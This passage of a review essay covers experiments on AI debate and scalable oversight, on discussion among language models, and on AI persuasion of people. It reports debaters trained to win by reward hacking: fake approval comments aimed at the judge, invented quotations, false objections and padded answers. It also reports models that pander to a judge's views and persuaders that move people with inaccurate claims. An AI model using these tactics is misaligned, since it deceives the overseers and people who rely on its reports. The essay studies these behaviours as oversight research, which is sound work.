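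Experiments on charity have had less consistent results. *Engaging Charitable Giving*, by Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, describes four online experiments. In most, participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning ten dollars and could promise some of it to charity. People who read a story about a child helped by donations tended to give about a dollar more than people who read something irrelevant. A philosophical argument for giving had no clear effect.

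Schwitzgebel and McVey then held a contest for an argument that would work. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, concerned trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children and is cheap to treat. It ran roughly as follows:

1. A gift of 25 dollars can prevent someone from going blind.
2. Most people would pay 25,000 dollars or more, if they could, to save their own child's sight.
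3. The suffering of a child in a poor country matters at least a thousandth as much as that of one's own child.
4. So it is good to give the 25 dollars.

Readers of this argument gave about four dollars on average, compared with about two and a half in the control group. The best of many entries will have been partly lucky, so the true effect is probably smaller. In a separate preregistered experiment, Lindauer and colleagues (2020) found that Singer's argument, which compares ignoring distant poverty to walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond, also increased donations. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of a photograph of a child in need.

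These donors were reading alone, with no group to please, so conformity explains little of what they did. The argument about trachoma is also an explicit appeal to consistency, because readers have to compare what they would do for their own child with what they will do for somebody else's. But it mentions children going blind, and without that it might have done no better than the arguments that failed. The argument also implies that people should do much more than give away part of a possible prize, so a reader who gave four dollars has not necessarily become more consistent.

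### Opinion over decades

A single conversation may affect opinions too little for an experiment to detect, but millions of conversations might still change a country's opinions. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) examined 44 years of American polls on moral issues. They started from the finding that liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives.

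If people change their minds when they hear arguments of a kind they accept, opinion should drift towards the positions that arguments about harm and fairness support best. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that banning same-sex marriage is unfair to the couple. He will recognise unfairness as a reason whatever his politics. If he replies that such marriages are unnatural, she may not see why that matters. Such exchanges are more likely to move him than her. The researchers predicted that the better a position fits arguments about harm and fairness, the faster it should gain support, among conservatives as well as liberals. The polls closely matched these predictions.

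However, the polls recorded people's opinions without recording their conversations, and each of the main surveys questioned mostly different people from the one before. Support for same-sex marriage could have grown because people heard good arguments, because a relative came out, because television changed, or because older people died and younger ones took their place. Each of these causes could favour the positions that are easiest to defend by appeal to harm and fairness.

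It would help to know whether people who often discuss moral and political questions change their views sooner than people who rarely do. But people who talk more about politics also tend to read more about it and have more education, and someone whose views are already changing may start more conversations. Even surveys that followed the same people for years could not fully separate these causes, because people choose whom they talk to. If discussion did cause the drift, the polls would show that arguments about harm and fairness persuade more people than other arguments do. A conservative who thinks that loyalty and purity matter in their own right could accept this and conclude that public debate makes people lose moral knowledge.

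## AI debate on questions with checkable answers

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can test AI debate directly by counting how often judges choose correctly after a debate. Since 2022 they have done this with questions about science-fiction stories, scientific facts, computer code and mathematics. Debate helped judges a good deal in some of these experiments, but in others it made no difference or misled them.

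### How a debate differs from a discussion

A group of people solving the four-card task are doing something quite different from the participants in an AI debate.

| | Group discussing a problem | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who believes what they argue | Usually everyone | Perhaps nobody, because experimenters often assign the sides |
| Who may change their mind | Everyone | The judge |
| Who gains from the right answer | Everyone | The judge, while each debater gains by winning |
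| Can the listener reply? | Yes | Only if the rules allow questions |
| How far the arguers outmatch the listener | Usually not far | Possibly a very long way |

Psychologists have studied the first difference in people. Some committees appoint a devil's advocate to oppose whatever the others favour. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with dissenters who meant what they said. Real dissenters led people to come up with more and better ideas. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for their original view.

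If AI debaters resemble devil's advocates, assigning them sides may make people think less openly. But Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether they reached a right answer, and her listeners already had a view to defend. The judge of an AI debate may start with no view, and hears two advocates who are both arguing assigned sides. It isn't clear what sincerity would mean for a language model, but experimenters can at least let the model choose its side, as one of the 2026 trials did.

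### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments used human writers in place of AI systems. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave online workers 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words and choose between two answers to a question about it. Workers were more accurate when they were shown quotations from the story supporting each answer. Adding a written argument for each answer did not clearly improve their accuracy further.

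The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the researchers tried again with replies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, chose the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgement. In the simpler version of the task, the judges were right 72 per cent of the time with the arguments and replies and 75 per cent of the time without them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

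In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, had read it and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the discussion. They were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were about equally accurate after debate and consultancy.

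In 46 per cent of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could correct her final reasoning. In consultancies, about half the judges' mistakes came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more reliable, and consultancy less reliable, as arguers become more skilled.

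*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without help. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where weaker AI judges could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

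In the experiments with hidden stories, debate probably helped partly by giving the judge evidence. Each debater had a reason to quote passages that weakened the other side's case, and the judge could trust the quotations. In the four-card task, by contrast, people already have all the information they need to solve it.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy can also make debate look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer with probability $q$, and the judge believes her with probability $t$, whichever side she takes. The judge is then right with probability

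$$qt+(1-q)(1-t).$$

If $q$ is one half, this equals one half whatever $t$ is, so a judge who can't recognise a bad argument does no better than chance. But if the consultant is right 90 per cent of the time and the judge always believes her, the judge is also right 90 per cent of the time, more than the 84 per cent that Michael and colleagues' judges achieved with debate.

Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case, to imitate an adviser who can't be trusted. It is a reasonable test for an AI system that has learned to sound right, but we can't infer much from it about what people would lose by consulting a fairly reliable system.

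Some of debate's advantage may also come just from hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people supervise AI systems, reports experiments on "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and the advocates never respond to each other. It performed best of the alternatives to debate that the experimenters tried.

### People judging scientific claims

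Carro and colleagues ran one of the largest recent trials with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Both copies had greater knowledge than the judge and presumably greater skill at arguing, but neither had a document that the judge lacked.

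Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Some then discussed the question in groups of two to four with a coordinator, or with two AI systems that argued for opposite sides, before choosing a third time.

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
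|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% | |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50% | 54% | 57% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, and those in the other rows are not. Even in the first row, accuracy began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. Judging by the percentages, there were roughly 90 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition, so a final gap of nine points could easily arise by chance. The similar rise among people who read a debate before talking to others makes a real benefit more likely, as does an earlier trial on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which accuracy was 70 per cent after debate and 60 per cent after consultancy.

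Judges could also tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be right. In Carro and colleagues' study, people made about 28 per cent of their judgements with at least 85 per cent confidence, and three-quarters of those were right.

More surprisingly, these groups did no better after three to ten minutes of discussion, although on Mercier and Sperber's account they should have. Perhaps the debaters had already given them the arguments, and nobody in the groups knew enough to add another. Few people know much about mirror life, whereas visitors to the French science fair at least knew something about football.

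Voting did better than discussion. Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups afterwards and took each group's majority answer, which was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 46 and 65 per cent. The participants had all read a debate but hadn't exchanged reasons with one another.

When AI systems judged the debates, the results depended on the model. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85 to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 72 to 48 per cent. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that a debate's order and structure strongly bias how language models rank its arguments. An AI judge that does well alone may therefore do worse after hearing both sides.

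### An objection the judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without two complications, assigned sides and hidden evidence. One AI system solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic then chose whether to agree. A weaker AI judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic, and the first system defended its own answer, so the experimenters weren't forcing it to argue for a mistake.

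The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule behind coloured grids. The researchers gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table shows how many points out of 100 the critic added to the judges' scores.

| Problems | Stronger system | Judge | Gain from the critic |
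|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small figures could be due to chance. The first gain halved to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions, but it remained significant.

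Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. For example, if the critic says that a program gives the wrong output for a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input to see whether it does. Where debate failed, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models.

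It fits what happens in the four-card task, where the listener can also check the explanation herself. These results are therefore consistent with the narrow view of AI debate. But they come only from problems where a critic can show that an answer is wrong, so they don't show how a critic would do on other problems.

Further exchanges did not measurably help judges, who did as well with just the solution and the critic's opening objection as they did after rebuttals. In preliminary tests, letting judges ask questions made no significant difference either. This is encouraging for someone who can only read a debate. But the findings may not apply to human judges, who can misunderstand a question in ways a debater would need to hear about to correct.

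### Training systems to win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used systems not trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right, voting eight times. If it sided with Alice in six votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Neither the judge nor the training process used the correct answers, which the researchers kept to measure progress.

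When Alice was trained without a critic, her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse, because she was learning to fool the judge. One trick was to add comments made to look like the judge's own approval of the solution. Sixty per cent of the way through training, she was doing this in nearly every answer.

With Bob as critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers trained her using the correct answers. The two-point improvement is small, but Alice kept most of it as training went on, which matters because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

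The researchers usually instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded at first, but as training rewarded him for winning, he almost stopped conceding and began quibbling about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, he won nearly every time by writing at great length, which the judge favored. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, which also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

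When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, even though she also started using capital letters and accusations. So a reply can matter after all when the critic has learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues (2026) similarly found that solutions improved while critics learned to deceive the judge with false objections.

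This bears out the sceptic's worry that AI debaters, unlike people solving a puzzle together, have no shared interest in the right answer. It also gives some support to Mercier and Sperber's idea that one-sided advocates can help a listener, since the judge did better with a quarrelsome critic than with none. But the judge was helped by word limits and by a task in which bad arithmetic can be detected. Kenton and colleagues consider it an open question whether the benefits would extend to tasks without verifiable answers, where a judge would find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

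### Arguments too long to check

Debate is supposed to work because an honest debater can point to the flaw in a false argument, but sometimes nobody can find the flaw. Suppose Alice offers a 100-step proof with one wrong step, and neither she nor Bob can tell which step it is. Bob suspects that the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, it will almost certainly be sound and Alice will win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can create such an argument fairly easily, while an honest one may need an impossible amount of computation to refute it.

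Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks each one is.
3. Alice picks one on which she thinks he is mistaken, and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something the judge can settle.

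Bob can now cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. In the example, he could give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent probability. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. To beat him, Alice has to name a step on which his estimate is wrong, and she doesn't know where the bad step is either.

But an honest Alice could face the same problem. If all 100 steps are sound, Bob's estimate for each is only one percentage point too low. Those errors would be hard to show, but together they make her true conclusion look more likely false than true. The researchers' guarantee that honesty can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if three independent witnesses are each 90 per cent reliable, the chance that all three are mistaken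 is one in a thousand. If each is 89 per cent reliable, the chance is still only about 1.3 in a thousand. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by the human's judgements. These analyses show that debaters can lead a judge to the conclusion that follows from her answers to the small questions, but they don't guarantee that the conclusion is right if she gets one of those answers wrong. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others which finds that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes.

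### Language models in discussion

Some researchers use "debate" for a different method that has no judge. Several language models answer a question, read one another's answers or criticisms, and revise their own answers. This looks more like the students in Lyon talking to their neighbours, because each participant has its own answer and may change it.

Collecting answers without discussion and choosing the most common one takes less computation than debate. In his review of earlier work, Pecher says that without careful tuning, discussions among models don't reliably do better than asking one model several times and choosing its most common answer.

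Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion in groups of AI judges who had each read a debate. They instructed some judges in each group to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a simple vote was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent after free discussion and 44 per cent when the judges had to agree.

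The copies tended to follow the majority. In free discussion, a quarter of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 per cent of those in the majority. Judges who alone were right gave up the right answer 26 per cent of the time, while those who alone were wrong adopted it 18 per cent of the time. If the right answer had prevailed, as it did among the students in Neuchâtel, the lone wrong judges would have switched more often than the lone right ones. But the correct judges had been instructed to hold their belief, whereas the students had worked out their answer and could explain it.

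Groups that mixed different models behaved more as the argumentative theory predicts. In groups of seven, lone or outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11 per cent of the time and adopted it 28 per cent of the time. Discussion raised these groups' accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, while groups of seven copies of one model did not improve. The mixed groups also had different personas and included other, perhaps more capable, models, so mixing models may not fully explain the difference.

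Pecher's master's thesis at the University of Bath tests the theory on such groups more directly. In his main experiment, four models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The models ranged from Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), to Mistral Large, with 675 billion. In each of four rounds, every model criticised the others' answers and then revised its own. Pecher told the critics to look for flaws, to keep them from agreeing out of politeness.

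The models' scores rose overall and moved closer together. Pecher then took away parts of the procedure to see what mattered:

- When critics supplied irrelevant remarks instead of criticism, the larger models barely changed and the smaller ones got worse.
- When each model revised its answers alone, scores stayed almost flat.
- When four copies of one model criticised each other, they didn't improve, and the small and medium-sized ones tended to get worse.

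Models were right in 16 to 18 more cases out of 200 when they discussed their answers in a group than when they revised alone (the thesis's text and table give slightly different totals). Mistral Large, the biggest model, did worse in a group than alone. Pecher concludes that the models need real criticism from others that differ from them, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies for people. He also read the discussions of ten questions. On a question about the exact words the Queen speaks to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*, the models talked past one another because they couldn't work out by reasoning a line they didn't remember. In a few discussions of another question, one model persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was a different model, although the record of their conversation showed otherwise.

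By Pecher's figures for the same ten discussions, about 90 per cent of valid criticisms came before a right answer, compared with 53 per cent of invalid ones. Easy questions could produce this pattern without any persuasion, since both the critics and the model they were criticising would be right about them.

Pecher ran each experiment three times and didn't test for statistical significance, so he rightly calls his results suggestive. His conclusion that arguing together may be "universally favourable" to reasoning alone goes well beyond them. He also didn't compare discussion with a vote. A weak model in a mixed group might improve just by copying the stronger models' answers, which would help little in a group of identical models. Replacing the discussion with irrelevant remarks removes the other models' answers as well as their reasons, so that test doesn't show which of the two helped.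 Pecher would need a version of the silent classes in Lyon, in which the models saw one another's answers but no arguments.

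## AI debate and AI dialogue on moral questions

Pecher could count his models' right answers because TruthfulQA comes with an answer key. Researchers who have AI systems debate moral questions have no such key, so they measure whether the systems end up agreeing, which side persuades a judge, or how far a person's opinion moves. People can agree, or change their minds, without being better informed or judging any better.

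### Models debating models

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used debate to test how firmly four older models held their moral choices. Each model chose between two actions in a scenario written in Chinese, argued for two rounds against a model defending the other action, and then chose again. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly kept their choices, while the Chinese models Ernie and ChatGLM were less definite. But a model may keep its choice because it has good reasons or because it ignores the other side's reasons, so firmness is weak evidence of good judgement.

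In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and others tested whether models argue better for what they "believe". They asked four models 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, several times in different words. They counted a consistent answer as a belief and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. Before some of the debates, they gave a model a description of the judge and let it choose which side to argue. The judge's described views always conflicted with the model's own. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

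This is a problem for anyone who wants her view tested. Irving and colleagues intended to let debaters choose their sides. But if both debaters know that the daughter is inclined to choose the care home, both might argue for it, and nobody would argue for keeping the promise. Assigning sides would prevent this, whatever its other drawbacks.

The real judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective. Debaters won more often when they argued for their own earlier view. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But on a given question the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever debater argued for it, and the researchers suspect that its prior opinions played a large part. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, as models with similar training might, the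 debaters' beliefs could have won because the judge already held them.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance in almost every pairing. These results show what persuades an AI judge, including factors unrelated to the merits of the case.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports on debates without a judge. The debates used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame. All the posts were ones on which commenters disagreed strongly. Each model in a pair gave one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was, and the pair had up to four rounds to agree. The table shows the results when both models answered at the same time and read each other's reasons afterwards.

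| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | How often each changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66% | 9% | Claude 28%, GPT 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 12% | Claude 34%, Gemini 33% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | 17% | GPT 1%, Gemini 41% |

GPT-4.1 seems almost never to change its verdict here. But when the models took turns and it answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent when it answered first. So GPT-4.1 tended to adopt Claude's verdict if it read it before giving its own, and hardly ever did if it read it afterwards. Claude presumably gave much the same reasons either way, so if those reasons had persuaded GPT-4.1, the timing shouldn't have mattered so much.

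In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the models also came to cite more similar values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the values in their explanations grew by 30 to 60 per cent. The models may have agreed because they had come to see the quarrel in the same way. Or a model may have changed its verdict for some other reason and then found values to match, as Haidt says people do. The experiment doesn't show which happened.

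Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, give judges a reason not to rely on how confident each debater is. They ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions, and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speeches to 83 per cent after the closing speeches. In 62 per cent of the debates, both sides finished at 75 per cent or more, though only one could win. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their estimates still rose to 57 per cent.

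These were policy debates rather than purely moral ones, and expecting to win is different from believing one's side is right. Still, if debaters grow more confident whatever their opponents say, the judge can't use their confidence to tell who is losing.

### Asking critical questions

Henselmans and colleagues avoid the need for a winner. Their method resembles cross-examination, with questions that depend on the kind of argument a model has used:

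1. A model gives its verdict on a dilemma and its reasons.
2. A second model identifies the type of argument, using a classification by Walton and others, and adapts the standard questions for that type to the case.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score the answers on whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason for it.

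Suppose the daughter argues that she should choose the care home because her father's safety matters more than her promise. A standard question to ask about this type of argument is whether another action would achieve the same goal. Asking whether anything else would keep him safe could lead her to think of the automatic gas valve.

The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. The two judge models agreed 90 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people settled the disagreements. About 18 per cent of the scores were failures, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two-thirds of those. The models' claims were nearly always relevant and reasonable, and the models rarely contradicted themselves. The weak defences failed because they didn't give enough reason for the conclusion, and they contained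 more hedging words than the strong ones.

But hedging is sometimes the right response to a good question. If the daughter hears about the valve and says perhaps her father could stay at home for now, her original argument will look weaker, though she may be thinking more clearly. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion. So the method measures how well someone defends a position, which is only part of judging well.

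The researchers also compared models' reasoning before a verdict with the explanation they then gave the reader. For every model they could compare, the explanation used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and the explanations were on average slightly harder to defend. A person who examines an AI system's stated case may therefore be testing something other than what led to its answer.

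### People discussing values with AI

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to act as a mediator, which tries to find a position that a group can accept. People wrote their opinions on a social or political issue, and the model drafted a statement for the group, then revised it in response to their criticisms. More than 5,000 people took part, and they generally preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. Their views also tended to converge.

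This is evidence of agreement. The successful statements reflected dissenters' views as well as the majority's, which seems a fair way to reach a decision that everyone has to live with. But a statement isn't right just because most people would endorse it, and the daughter may have nobody she needs to compromise with.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued about a political issue with a chatbot that took the other side. Some defended their own opinion, while others argued against it, so the chatbot defended what they really thought. The researchers expected arguing for the opposing view to make people reconsider, but it worked less well than they had hoped. Seeing a knowledgeable chatbot make their own case eloquently seems to have made these participants less willing to reconsider. Those who defended their own opinion, and so faced opposing arguments, softened their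 stance and came to think better of people who disagreed with them.

An AI system that agrees with its user may therefore harm reflection more than one that argues back. Cheng and others (2026), cited by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, report that flattering AI systems make people less inclined to act considerately and more dependent on them. But a softer moral stance isn't necessarily better. Someone who was right to condemn factory farming would gain nothing from condemning it less firmly, though she might gain from understanding people who don't condemn it.

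A Socratic partner would ask questions and leave the person to work out the answer. The critical questions come close to this, but Henselmans and colleagues put them to AI systems, so their results don't show whether people would reason better after answering them.

### Too many claims to check

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. In the first three experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion relative to that group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

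| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders.

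Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The unrestricted systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across all persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views.

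Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People's suspicion that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

This is awkward for Mercier and Sperber, who rely on listeners to keep speakers honest. They could reply, as with the vaccination statistics, that judging whether a reason supports a conclusion is different from knowing whether a figure is true. That is fair, but policy arguments consist largely of such figures, so a listener can judge every step correctly and still accept a conclusion that rests on false figures.

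The speed also matters for the theory because listeners' defences presumably developed in conversation with people, who have to stop and think. At a minute per claim, checking 37 claims would take over half an hour, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Readers can slow down and designers can impose a word limit, so the speed looks easier to fix than the inability to recognise a false claim.

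Being persuaded can be reasonable. Someone who learns a dozen relevant facts ought to change her mind if they support the other view, and the debaters had chosen policies they expected to defend well. The experiments show that people were persuaded, but not whether their opinions got better or worse.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

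The fourth experiment, on giving to charity, came closer to a moral choice. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

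### What an opponent can expose

Everyone in these experiments heard from only one persuader. Supporters of AI debate can reply that an opponent would have pointed out the false claims. Two trials described earlier let us test this reply, though both used factual questions.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and others recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants made 896 judgements in total about whether claims were true. Before each final judgement, they questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

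| Judges' beliefs | Right before and after debate | Right before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64%, then 71% | 63%, then 56% |
| Sceptical | 62%, then 69% | 59%, then 64% |
| All | 63%, then 70% | 61%, then 60% |

With a single adviser, people were more likely to be persuaded of a right answer than a wrong one. Those who started with the wrong answer switched 75 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, while those who started with the right answer switched 51 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. At these rates, if half the arguments a listener heard were for right answers, about 60 per cent of her switches would be to right answers.

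Debate mainly protected people from being talked out of right answers. Among judges who started out right but not very sure, 12 per cent gave up the right answer after a debate, compared with 41 per cent after hearing one adviser. Among those who started out right and sure, the figures were 13 and 27 per cent. Debate did not correct wrong answers significantly more often than the adviser did. Debate's advantage over the adviser among sceptics could also have been due to chance, but sceptics improved about as much after debate as everyone else.

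This is good evidence that an opponent can expose a bad argument, and a trial by Carro and colleagues gives some further support. They also tested whether reading a debate about one claim helped people judge a related claim. Accuracy was 51 per cent before the debate and 58 per cent after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results from their AI judges are a reason for caution. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading the debate raised accuracy from 91 to 97 per cent among the copies told to hold a true general belief, and lowered it from 11 to 4 per cent among those told to hold a false one. Both groups read the same arguments, and each moved further towards the belief it had been assigned. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to hold a false belief, reading the debate raised its accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent.

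Claims about COVID-19 can be contested without being moral claims. One of the researchers' examples is the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks. Scientists can test this, though people may disagree about it because of their politics. Whether a school should make a child wear a mask that distresses him is a moral question, and people who agree on every fact about masks can still answer it differently. Some moral questions are hardly contested, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun.

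Rahman and others' results therefore support using debate on the factual parts of a moral question, even when people have strong feelings about them. They are less informative about the rest, because the debaters most often argued by presenting conflicting evidence. On a question of value, a debater would have to offer a counterexample or point out an inconsistency instead, and these trials don't show how well an opponent can expose a bad argument that way.

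### The missing experiment

None of these studies puts the same moral questions to people under AI debate and under the obvious alternatives. An experiment that did so could assign people at random to one of four conditions:

- **AI debate.** Two systems argue for opposite answers and reply to each other.
- **One-sided advice.** One system argues for one answer, which for half the participants is the answer they already favour.
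- **Balanced reading.** Participants read the debaters' opening cases for both answers, expanded to the same total length, with no replies.
- **Solitary reflection.** Participants write down their own reasons for and against, with no AI system.

Everyone would first record an answer, their reasons and how sure they were. They would all have the same amount of time, and the three sets of AI material would be equally long. Otherwise debate might do better only because it contained more facts or kept people thinking longer.

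The questions would need a factual part and an evaluative part, as the ones about the care home and factory-farmed pork have. Researchers would measure persuasion by how much people's answers changed, agreement by how much the spread of answers narrowed, and knowledge by a short test of the relevant facts. To assess judgement, they could ask participants to state the opposing argument fairly, to judge a second case with the same structure as a check on their consistency, and to answer critical questions. Graders who didn't know which condition a participant had been in would score the answers.

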